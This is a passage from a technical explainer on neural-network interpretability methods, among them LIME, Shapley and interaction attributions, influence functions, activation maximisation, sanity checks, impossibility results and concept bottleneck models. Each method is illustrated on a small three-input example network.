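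LIME runs the network on many altered copies of the input, then fits its simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If the simple model is linear, its coefficients are the scores.

Suppose we use all eight possible inputs as the altered copies of (1, 1, 1) and halve a copy's weight for each of x1, x2 and x3 that is off. The weighted average output is 1/3 among copies with x1 on and 2/3 among those with x1 off. The coefficient of x1 is the difference, −1/3, and LIME gives (−1/3, −1/3, 0). With equal weights the scores would be (0, 0, 0), and as the weight concentrates on the nearest copies they approach (−1, −1, 0). The user's choice of neighbourhood width therefore determines whether LIME's scores are closer to the Shapley values or to the occlusion scores. With one particular weighting the coefficients equal the Shapley values, and KernelSHAP, a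 popular tool, uses that weighting to estimate them.

| Method | Comparison | Scores at (1, 1, 1) | Cost for n inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | slope at the input | (−1, −1, 0) | one backward pass |
| Occlusion | one input set to 0 | (−1, −1, 0) | n + 1 runs |
| Integrated gradients | from (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | from (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | the same |
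| Integrated gradients | from (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | the same |
| Exact Shapley values | from (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2^n runs |
| Exact Shapley values | average of eight baselines | (−1/4, −1/4, 0) | 2^n runs per baseline |
| LIME | weight halves per input off | (−1/3, −1/3, 0) | one run per altered copy |

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that we can learn about the network from a disagreement between two methods only if both are based on the same choices. The table supports this conclusion, since every row describes the same network at the same input.

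### Interactions and their price

It is still odd that x1 and x2, which decide everything, can score the same as x3, which decides nothing. The reason is easier to see from a formula that gives the right output for all eight on-off inputs:

```
y  =  x1 + x2 - 2*x1*x2
```

x1 and x2 each add 1 on their own, and having both on subtracts 2. This −2 is an interaction that belongs to the pair, so a list with one score per input has no separate entry for it. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes fourteen methods as different rules for dividing up such effects. Shapley values split the −2 equally, so x1 gets 1 − 1 = 0 because its own effect and its share of the interaction cancel. x3 also scores 0, but because it has no effects. Occlusion assigns the full −2 to each input in the pair, so x1 gets 1 − 2 = −1, and the scores add up to −2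 although the output is the same at (1, 1, 1) as at (0, 0, 0).

The repair is to give pairs their own scores. The interaction of x1 and x2 is the effect of switching both on, minus the effects of switching on each alone:

```
f(1,1,0) - f(1,0,0) - f(0,1,0) + f(0,0,0)  =  0 - 1 - 1 + 0  =  -2
```

The result is also −2 with x3 on, so the Shapley interaction, which is the average over both cases, is −2. One version of it, the Shapley–Taylor index, assigns 1 to x1, 1 to x2, −2 to the pair, and 0 to everything else, and these scores completely describe what the network does.

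However, scoring groups of inputs makes the list much longer. A hundred inputs have 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. Someone who can read only a few scores has to hope that most of them are negligible, and computing them all soon becomes infeasible.

### Prompts and written reasoning

A language model's inputs are usually tokens, the words or pieces of words in the prompt. The output has to be a single number, such as the probability of the model's original answer. Interactions are common in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which a model rates as positive. Masking "never" makes the rating negative. Methods that score single words therefore mark "never" and "fails" as positive, although only the combination is.

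Earlier methods for scoring interactions stopped at about 20 inputs, while SPEX reaches about 1,000. It writes the output as a sum of terms, each of which changes sign depending on whether an odd or even number of inputs in some set is on. The example network needs only two of its eight possible terms:

```
y  =  1/2 - 1/2 * (-1)^(x1 + x2)
```

SPEX assumes that a language model's output likewise depends on only a few large terms. To find those terms without trying every set, it chooses masks using a technique from error-correcting codes. Kang and colleagues found that the terms reconstructed the model's outputs on masked prompts up to 20% better than single-word scores did. SPEX only requires running the model, so they could also apply it to GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public.

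It still needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five among 100 inputs. At one second per run, one explanation takes about five and a half hours. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of runs about tenfold by fitting decision trees to the masked results. The trees work well because large interactions usually come with large effects for smaller sets of the same inputs. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 samples from each of two tasks and found that, on average, over 80% of the sets formed by removing one input from an important set were also important. The example network is an exception, since it has a large term for the pair and none for x1 or x2 alone. A language model that computed something like XOR on two distant words could be hard for ProxySPEX for the same reason.

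Other methods gain speed by ignoring interactions or only approximating them. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which uses second derivatives as well as slopes, reports 1,230 seconds per 1,000 prompts of 2,048 tokens, or a little over a second each. Splitting the prompt into overlapping windows cuts this to 690 seconds, with somewhat worse scores. Those times are practical at this length, but *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) points out that current models typically accept up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. That paper uses AttnLRP, one of a family of methods that pass the output backwards layer by layer, dividing it at each unit among that unit's inputs. According to Sarpong and Commey, the basic computation for this family is about one forward pass and one backward pass.

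When a model writes out its reasoning, its answer may depend on the prompt mainly through the words it wrote in between, so a method that measures only direct influence will miss most of the prompt's effect. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes scoring every token's influence on every later token and then following that influence through the chain. (These graphs link tokens, unlike the graphs of a network's internal features that some researchers use in reverse-engineering.) Suppose a prompt asks a model to add 5 and 7 and double the result, and the model writes "12" and then "24". Suppose also that 0.8 of the influence on "24" comes from "12" and 0.2 from the word "double", and that the influence on "12" comes equally from "5" and "7". Then "5" and "7" each get a score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, whereas a method that measures only direct influence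 would give them 0.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, score whole sentences of the reasoning instead of individual tokens. They find that a few sentences have an outsized influence on what follows, typically those in which the model plans its approach or reconsiders an earlier step. A list of sentences is much easier to read than thousands of token scores.

### Scoring training examples

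Attribution to training data concerns why the network learned to behave as it does. The direct method is to remove an example, train the network again and compare, but this costs a full training run per example. An influence function, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in a 2017 paper that Roy and colleagues cite, estimates the result without retraining. It predicts how the loss on a test input, the error that training tries to reduce, would change if a training example had slightly more weight:

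```
influence  =  - (test gradient) * (inverse Hessian) * (training gradient)
```

These gradients are slopes of the loss with respect to the network's weights, not its inputs. The training gradient shows which way the example pushes the weights. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts that push into how far the weights move. The test gradient then converts that movement into a change in the test loss.

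Suppose someone trains only the weight w from h2 to the output, using the eight rows of the example network's table and half the squared error as the loss. One label is wrong, so that (1, 1, 0) has the label 1 instead of 0. Only the two rows with h2 = 1 affect w. The output for both is 2 + w, while their labels are 1 and 0, so training settles halfway, at w = −1.5 and an output of 0.5. With (1, 1, 1) as the test input:

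```
Hessian                        =  (1 + 1) / 8          =  1/4, with inverse 4
test gradient at (1,1,1)       =  (0.5 - 0) * 1        =  0.5
training gradient at (1,1,0)   =  (0.5 - 1) * 1        = -0.5
influence of (1,1,0)           =  -0.5 * 4 * (-0.5)    =  1
```

The positive score correctly marks the mislabelled row as harmful. The correct row (1, 1, 1) scores −1, and the other six rows score 0. Removing one of eight examples takes away a weight of 1/8, so the formula predicts that the test loss will fall by 1/8. Retraining without the bad row gives w = −2 and lowers the loss from 1/8 to 0, as predicted. The exact match is partly luck, because the same estimate for the output predicts 0.25 when the true value is 0.

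If all eight labels are right, training reaches w = −2 and every error is 0, so every gradient and every influence is also 0. But if both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) had been missing from the training set, the network could not have learned w. Each example seems unnecessary because the other is present. Scores for single examples miss this, just as scores for single inputs miss interactions.

For a network with a billion weights, the Hessian has 10^18 entries and would take up about four million terabytes, which is too much to store, let alone invert. One approximation avoids storing it by solving for the inverse times the test gradient in many small steps, each of which takes about as much computation as a few gradients. Another ignores interactions between weights in different layers and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. Researchers also compress each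 gradient to a few thousand numbers, or drop the Hessian and compare the gradients of test and training examples directly. When they use the Hessian of a large network, they usually add a small correction to make it invertible, because many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same. Even with these approximations, they have to compute a gradient for every candidate example, and language models train on so much text that in practice they have to choose the candidates first with a faster search.

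*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the scoring of inputs, training data and internal components together, and ProxySPEX shows a benefit of doing so. Butler and colleagues treated training images as inputs that could be present or absent, and found some pairs that were worth more together than separately and others that duplicated each other. This addresses the problem of the two redundant rows, but they tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, which is a much easier setting than a language model's training text.

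### Finding the ideal input

Activation maximisation explains a unit by constructing the input that activates it most. Starting from a random input and keeping the weights fixed, it computes the slope of the unit's activation with respect to each input value, adjusts the input slightly to raise the activation, and repeats.

For h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), this search never ends if it starts where h2 is above 0, because raising x1 and x2 always increases h2. It passes through points such as (50, 60, 0.3), where h2 is 109. Limiting every input to the range from 0 to 1 stops the search at x1 = x2 = 1, but x3 stays where it started because h2 doesn't depend on it. Adding a mild penalty on the size of the inputs brings x3 down to 0. The result is (1, 1, 0), which makes it clear that h2 responds to x1 and x2 being on together.

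Limits and penalties of this kind are called regularisation. Without it, a search over images tends to produce something like static, because a network may respond strongly to the combined effect of thousands of tiny pixel changes. Common remedies penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur and shift the image slightly between steps, to favour more natural-looking pictures.

The regularisation affects which input the search finds. The output y reaches its maximum of 1 wherever x1 + x2 = 1. Among these inputs, the penalty on size favours (0.5, 0.5, 0), in which both switches are half on. This input never occurs, and it obscures that y responds when exactly one switch is on. A penalty that favoured values near 0 or 1 would lead to (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), depending on where the search started, so a user would need several searches to find both. Text is harder still because one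 word can't be changed gradually into another, so the search has to try substitutions.

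## Testing an attribution

Anyone can check an attribution for the example network against its table of eight rows. Large networks have no such table, so people tend to judge their attributions by appearance. For an image classifier, software usually displays the scores as a heat map, or saliency map, with the high-scoring pixels in bright colours. A map looks right if the bright area covers the bird in a picture of a bird, but a map that had nothing to do with the network might look just as right.

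### Randomising the network

A trained network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when random numbers replace the weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the layers one after another, from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They point out that if an explanation stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

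Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to score whole regions of a picture. But the maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. This method computes slopes with an ordinary backward pass, except that it discards every negative slope it meets at a hidden unit. We can see the effect by comparing the example network with its faulty copy, in which the output weight of h2 is 0 instead of −2. At (1, 1, 1) the scores are:

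| Network | Gradient times input | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Example network | (−1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Faulty copy | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

In the example network, the slope that reaches h2 is −2, so guided backpropagation discards it and scores the inputs as if h2 did not exist. The scores are therefore the same for both networks. They also have the wrong sign for the example network, where switching off x1 or x2 raises the output.

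For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, also stayed similar. But when they included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. For a white digit on a black background, every black pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are, so even a random network's scores trace the digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures very similar to these maps.

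*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the pictures used. When a picture contains only one object, maps of a trained network and a random one may both outline it. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This supports using guided backpropagation to find the relevant object, but it doesn't correct the signs in the table above.

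Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps from a new image classifier and reports that they change considerably. But passing the test proves little, because a program that generated random scores using the network's weights as the seed would also pass.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. Their analysis, standard for the time, found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on explaining neural networks has the same kind of problem. They collect reports of four methods giving plausible explanations of random networks: attribution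 (in the 2018 randomisation study), probes (simple decoders), sparse autoencoders (which split a network's activations into features that people then try to name) and causal analyses of internal parts. Their own experiments cover only probes.

They propose a statistical test. The researcher chooses a measure of how well an explanation fits, computes it for the trained network, and then repeats the whole analysis on B randomised copies:

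```
p  =  (1 + number of random copies that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)
```

A small p means random networks rarely yield such a good explanation. For attribution, Méloux and colleagues suggest correlating the scores with the effects of changing the inputs. Guided backpropagation would do badly on this measure in the example network. At (1, 1, 1), its scores are (1, 1, 0) and the inputs' effects, measured by occlusion, are (−1, −1, 0), so their correlation is −1.

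One experiment used probes trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a language model. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from random copies of it at any layer. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, the middle layers passed the test. The test can therefore reject some findings and keep others. But with 20 random copies, as in these experiments, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. If even one copy does as well as the trained model, the p-value rises to 9.5% and the finding misses the usual 5% threshold. A negative result from so few copies is therefore weak evidence that the trained model has learned nothing.

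Méloux and colleagues call correcting for such artefacts "a very low bar". They think the underlying problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same observations. They want researchers to state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, and to report its uncertainty as they would when estimating a drug's effect.

### Models with known answers

Another test is to apply a method to a model so simple that the right answer is obvious. Kindermans and colleagues used the linear model described earlier, in which one input is a quantity of interest plus noise and the other is the noise alone. They showed that guided backpropagation, the similar but older DeConvNet, and layer-wise relevance propagation (the family that includes AttnLRP) all fail to identify the informative part of the input.

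Guided backpropagation and DeConvNet return the weights, 1 and −1, because the model has no hidden units. These weights depend heavily on the noise. If the second input contained twice the noise, the weights would have to be 1 and −0.5, and the explanation would change even though the quantity of interest had not moved. Layer-wise relevance propagation multiplies each weight by its input, so its scores also include the noise.

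As with gradient times input, this is a failure only if the goal is to find where the information is. A result from a linear model is also weak evidence about deep networks by itself. But Kindermans and colleagues found that in the image classifier VGG16, a unit's weights captured less of the information in its input than a direction learned from data did.

### Changing the scene

People often use heat maps to explain what game-playing agents are doing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. Every claim assumed the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

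Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims with versions of Atari games whose state they could change directly. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to make a tunnel through it. The heat map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the brightness should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the wall sideways. Instead, the brightness faded when they moved the wall left and grew when they moved it right. Moving the ball and the paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

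In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent's rewards changed in every case, typically because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. Changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in brightness, with coefficients between 0.041 and 0.274.

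The third claim was that enemies grow brighter on the map as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, brightness had no substantial relationship to distance, and moving the enemies made almost no difference. In this case the error came from the people watching the map, who had seen a pattern that wasn't there, rather than from the map itself.

These experiments used one type of agent and two games, and they tested the conclusions people drew from the maps more than the maps themselves. An agent that aims only at tunnels on the right could produce exactly the same Breakout maps. The maps would then be accurate even though the general claim about tunnels was false. Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them.

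### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these mistakes are unavoidable for a large class of methods, those that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the popular tool based on Shapley values, have both properties.

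The theorem also assumes that the user wants to know how the output depends on one input within some range around its actual value. The input must be able to vary within that range, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside it. The model must come from a class rich enough to allow any behavior inside the range while the output can still vary freely outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

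The idea of the proof needs only one input. Suppose x is income, its value is 1, the baseline is 0, and two networks compute:

```
f(x)  =  ReLU(x)
g(x)  =  4*ReLU(x) - 6*ReLU(x - 0.5)
```

Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method must give income a score of 1 in both. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 4 − 6 = −2, so a little more income would raise the output of f and lower the output of g. A reader can't tell from the score which way the output would move.

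Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any score and any two kinds of behaviour near the input. Whatever rule someone uses to read the scores, the worst-case chances of being right about the two kinds of behaviour add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. A high score therefore doesn't establish that raising an input will raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't establish that the input is irrelevant. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero were irrelevant. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the example network, which has only on-off inputs, but the network shows the same problem. With a baseline of zeros, x1 scores 0 at (1, 1, 1), yet switching it off changes the output.

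Real networks may behave better than the worst case in a theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. They used each method to judge whether a higher value of a feature would raise the output on average, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result matters less in practice because the questions concerned single pixels, which people rarely ask about.

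Despite the theorem, the gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change, and most attribution methods are correct for linear models. For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model many times with the relevant input changed. For example, a lender can check whether more income would help an applicant by raising the income figure and running the network again.

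If two inputs nearly always agree in the training data, one training run may produce a network that relies on the first, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on the second. The 2026 preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of such strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Can the ideal input mislead?

Activation maximisation, the search for the input that excites a unit most, needs separate tests because it describes a unit in general and not a single decision. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) began *Don't trust your eyes* by trying to fool the method. They modified an image classifier by adding a circuit that distinguishes photographs from the artificial pictures that occur during the search. The unit still responds normally to photographs, but its response to artificial pictures follows a pattern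 that the researchers chose, which made the search produce the Mona Lisa. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The maker of a network could therefore control what an auditor sees when inspecting it with such pictures.

Most networks have no such circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary classifier, Inception-V1. They generated an ideal picture for each class and compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, two photographs have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same class and 0 if they are of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the ideal pictures were close to 0, so a photograph of a cat was about as similar to an ideal cat as to a photograph of a pizza. The similarity increased in the last third. This is strong evidence that the network processes these pictures differently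 from photographs, although it comes from one network and one way of making the pictures.

Another limitation is that the highest and lowest points of a function usually reveal little about the rest of it. For example, the output y is highest at (1, 0, 0) and lowest at (0, 0, 0). A network that outputs only x1 reaches the same two values at those inputs. The two networks give different outputs at (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), but someone who saw only the extreme inputs couldn't tell them apart.

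Geirhos and colleagues prove that such pictures can't guarantee correct predictions for neural networks in general, even about whether the unit's value on a new input will be closer to its highest or its lowest. This remains true even if the function is known to always rise with its inputs. A full guarantee exists only for functions that are constant or are straight lines in a single input. A guarantee is a demanding standard, and a method can be useful without one. They still recommend the pictures for exploration, preferably alongside real examples that excite the unit.

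Even a picture that people find meaningful is weak evidence about the unit. *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* notes that random mixtures of units produce pictures just as understandable as those for single units.

### What attribution is still good for

One reasonable defence of attribution against many of these results is that people read too much into the scores. Integrated gradients divides the difference between two outputs among the inputs. "Compared with an income of 0, this income added 1 to the output" is true of both f and g, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction about a slightly higher income. If whoever computes the scores states the baseline and what is being compared, the scores are correct for that narrow comparison.

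Attributions can also be a quick way to find faults, such as the reliance of Sundararajan and colleagues' question classifier on the name "charles". A developer who suspects this can replace the name and rerun the classifier in seconds, so a false alarm wastes little time. Missing a fault can be much more serious, and a low attribution score does not show that an input is harmless.

The defence is weaker when the explanation is for someone who can't run the network. A developer can check a suspicion, but a patient or loan applicant has to accept the scores as given and is unlikely to know what a baseline is.

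### Where, but not what

Roy and colleagues consider inflexibility the most important weakness of attribution, and add that interpreting its explanations "may be highly subjective". A heat map can show that part of an X-ray influenced a diagnosis, but not whether the network responded to a tumour, a scar or a mark on the film, so the radiologist has to judge which it was.

In the example network, too, the scores identify which inputs matter but not how the network uses them. At (1, 1, 1), gradient times input gives (−1, −1, 0). A network that computes 2 − x1 − x2 also outputs 0 at that point and gets the same scores. A user might conclude that x1 and x2 each lower the output. This is true everywhere for the second network, but in the example network either one raises the output when the other is off.

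People are not good at predicting a model's outputs from explanations of it. *Possible research directions* describes a 2020 experiment by Hase and colleagues in which 32 students with some training in computing or statistics tried to do this. Of the four explanation methods tested, only LIME improved their predictions significantly, and it did so for a table of personal data but not for film reviews. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

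Attribution has some flexibility. Interaction scores come closer to describing what a network does, and they describe the example network completely. Attribution can also produce ordinary sentences, such as "The output would have been 1 with x1 off" for a refused applicant. But all of these explanations are about inputs, so they can't describe an intermediate step or a belief about the situation, such as which room the duck is in.

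### Verdict on the five criteria

Attribution is minimally interfering, and no later evidence challenges this. It is scalable when it needs only one backward pass, but much less so when it needs thousands of runs.

Whether an attribution is grounded depends on the inputs. In a loan application, "income" already means something to the user, but a pixel in an image does not. A heat map therefore becomes an explanation only when a viewer recognises something in the bright area, such as a bird's head, which the method does not identify. Even with named inputs, a score of 0.3 has no clear meaning until the user knows what comparison produced it. Ideal inputs are also grounded only when people can recognise what they show, and people often struggle to do so.

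The 2022 assessment of faithfulness was that some attribution methods had failed tests. The impossibility theorem worsens that assessment for integrated gradients and SHAP, at least when users want to know what would happen if an input changed. Many people had considered these two methods more reliable. Plain gradients do better, but only for very small changes. Attribution remains inflexible because more elaborate scores still give the same basic kind of explanation.

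Roy and colleagues criticise Anchors, along with LIME, as local and computationally demanding to scale. Anchors looks for a rule that keeps the output the same, or nearly always the same, whatever the other inputs are. At (1, 1, 1) the rule is "x1 and x2 are both on, so the output is 0", which explains the output better than any of the scores. But it covers only two of the eight input combinations, and the other six need three more rules. Checking the rule takes two runs, one for each value of x3. With 30 on-off inputs, a rule about two of them would leave about 268 million combinations of the rest, so the method has to test a sample, which leaves some uncertainty.

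## Building structure into the network

Attribution explains a network in terms of its inputs or training examples because the network's intermediate values have no agreed meaning. A designer can decide before training what some of those values will stand for and make the prediction depend on them. Roy and colleagues find such networks attractive because their explanations are "both grounded and faithful by design". They say the drawbacks are that someone has to alter the network, that this requires expert knowledge or extra data, and that the network can give only the kind of explanation chosen in advance.

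### Concepts between input and output

The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested it on medical images and photographs of birds. A concept here is a property that people have a name for, such as whether a knee has a bone spur or whether a bird has black wings. The designer chooses the concepts and collects training examples labelled with both the right answer and the right value of every concept. One part of the network predicts the concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. After training, a user can read the predicted concepts, overwrite one and see whether the answer changes.

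Koh and colleagues build such a model from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. During training, they add a penalty whenever a unit's value differs from the label for its concept. People label concepts only for the training data, since the finished model predicts them itself.

For the example network, suitable concepts are c1, "at least one of x1 and x2 is on", and c2, "both are on":

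```
c1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
c2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = c1 - c2
```

| How many of x1 and x2 are on | c1 | c2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the same function as before. The old unit h2 equals c2, and h1 equals c1 + c2, so h1 − 2·h2 equals c1 − c2.

At (1, 1, 1) both concepts are 1 and the output is 0. Setting c2 to 0 changes the output to 1, the network's output when only one of the two inputs is on. Earlier, setting h2 to 0 gave an output of 2 and put the network in a state that no input produces. This intervention is easier to interpret because the combination c1 = 1 and c2 = 0 occurs for four of the eight inputs.

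Some interventions still make no sense. Setting c1 to 0 while c2 stays at 1 means that neither input is on and that both are, and the output is −1. A user who changes one concept may have to change others that depend on it. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a variant from 2024 that also learns how the concepts vary together, which can help adjust related concepts after a correction.

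### Training the two parts

Training involves two losses. The task loss measures errors in the answer, and the concept loss measures errors in the predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- In independent training, the concept part learns from the concept labels, and the answer part learns from the true concept values. The answer part never sees a predicted concept until training is over.
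- In sequential training, the concept part learns as before, and the answer part then learns from its predictions, so it can adjust to their errors.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by reducing a weighted sum of the two losses.

```
total loss  =  task loss + lambda * concept loss
```

Lambda sets how much the concepts matter in joint training. When lambda is close to 0, joint training produces an ordinary network whose middle layer happens to have as many units as there are concepts. As lambda grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

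The part of the network that detects concepts is still unreadable. For the X-rays, it was ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. A doctor can learn that the model gave a severe grade because it detected a narrow joint space, but not how it detected that.

### Knees and birds

The medical task was to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 data points. Koh and colleagues chose ten concepts that radiologists already use for this, such as the narrowing of the joint space. The other task was to identify a bird's species from 200 possibilities, using 11,788 photographs and 112 yes-or-no concepts about features such as wing colour and beak shape. The researchers compared the bottleneck models with a standard network trained without the concept labels, and with a multitask network that learned to predict the concepts but did not have to base its answers on them.

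| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

(The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.)

Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models competitive, which is fair for the knee results. The bottlenecks did at least as well as the standard network there, and the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. The description is generous for birds, where the sequential bottleneck made 39% more mistakes than the standard network and the joint bottleneck made 14% more. The multitask network is arguably the fairer comparison because it also had the concept labels, and it did better than the standard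 network on birds.

The bottlenecks did better than the standard network when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in the same kind of place during training, then changed the pairings for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds during training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues warn that other concepts or other changes might not give the same benefit.

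### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that concept and let the model recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted concept values with those in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts.

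These gains are probably larger than real users would get. The bird test assumed that people never misjudge a feature and that all birds of a species look alike. The knee test was more realistic because the corrections mostly came from a single radiologist's readings, but nobody tested a radiologist working with the model.

How much corrections helped depended on how the model was trained. Independent training gave the best knee results when all ten concepts were corrected, because its answer part had learned from true concepts, but it was slightly worse without corrections. A joint model with lambda at only 0.01 got slightly worse when true concepts replaced its predictions, which Koh and colleagues attribute to concepts that did not match their labels well. Corrections also helped less when the answer part was a single linear layer instead of a small three-layer network, even though accuracy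 before corrections was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

A correction changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the knee, so the explanation is causal only with respect to the model. For example, swelling may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the value for "swelling" can then make the model's grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

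### Leakage

A concept can have the right value for every input and still carry information not covered by its name. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the example network has a new target that is 1 if exactly one of x1 and x2 is on and x3 is off, and 0 otherwise. The designer keeps c1 and c2, so no concept represents x3.

If the concepts can only be 0 or 1, no answer part can get every input right. Four inputs have c1 = 1 and c2 = 0, but the correct output is 1 for two of them and 0 for the other two. The squared error is smallest when the output is 0.5 for all four, which gives an average squared error of 0.125 over the eight inputs.

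In practice, predicted concepts usually take values in between. Suppose that whenever at least one of x1 and x2 is on, the concept part sets c1 to 1.0 if x3 is off and 0.9 if x3 is on. Suppose also that the answer part computes:

```
y  =  ReLU(10*(c1 - c2) - 9)

at (1,0,0):  c1 = 1.0, c2 = 0    y = ReLU(10 - 9)  =  1
at (1,0,1):  c1 = 0.9, c2 = 0    y = ReLU(9 - 9)   =  0
```

The network also gives the right output for the other inputs, so it now makes no errors. A user who reads any value above 0.5 as "yes" will find both concepts correct for all eight inputs. But the output depends on x3, and the user can't tell that from either concept's name.

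Joint training encourages this solution. Three inputs have a c1 that is wrong by 0.1, so the average squared concept error is 3 × 0.01 / 8 = 0.00375. The total loss is 0.00375 times lambda, compared with 0.125 for exact concepts, so the leaking network has the lower loss whenever lambda is below about 33. Raising lambda further doesn't solve the problem, because a difference of 0.01 between the two values of c1 would carry the same information with a hundredth of the concept loss. The answer part would only need larger weights to use it. In a real network, noise and limits on the weights would make the differences useless once they were small enough.

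If x3 were an applicant's sex, a lender could publish the concepts behind a refusal without revealing that sex determined the outcome. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. At (1, 0, 1), changing c1 from 0.9 to its true value of 1 changes the output from a correct 0 to an incorrect 1. This may have happened in the knee model that got worse when it received true concepts, although Koh and colleagues did not test for it.

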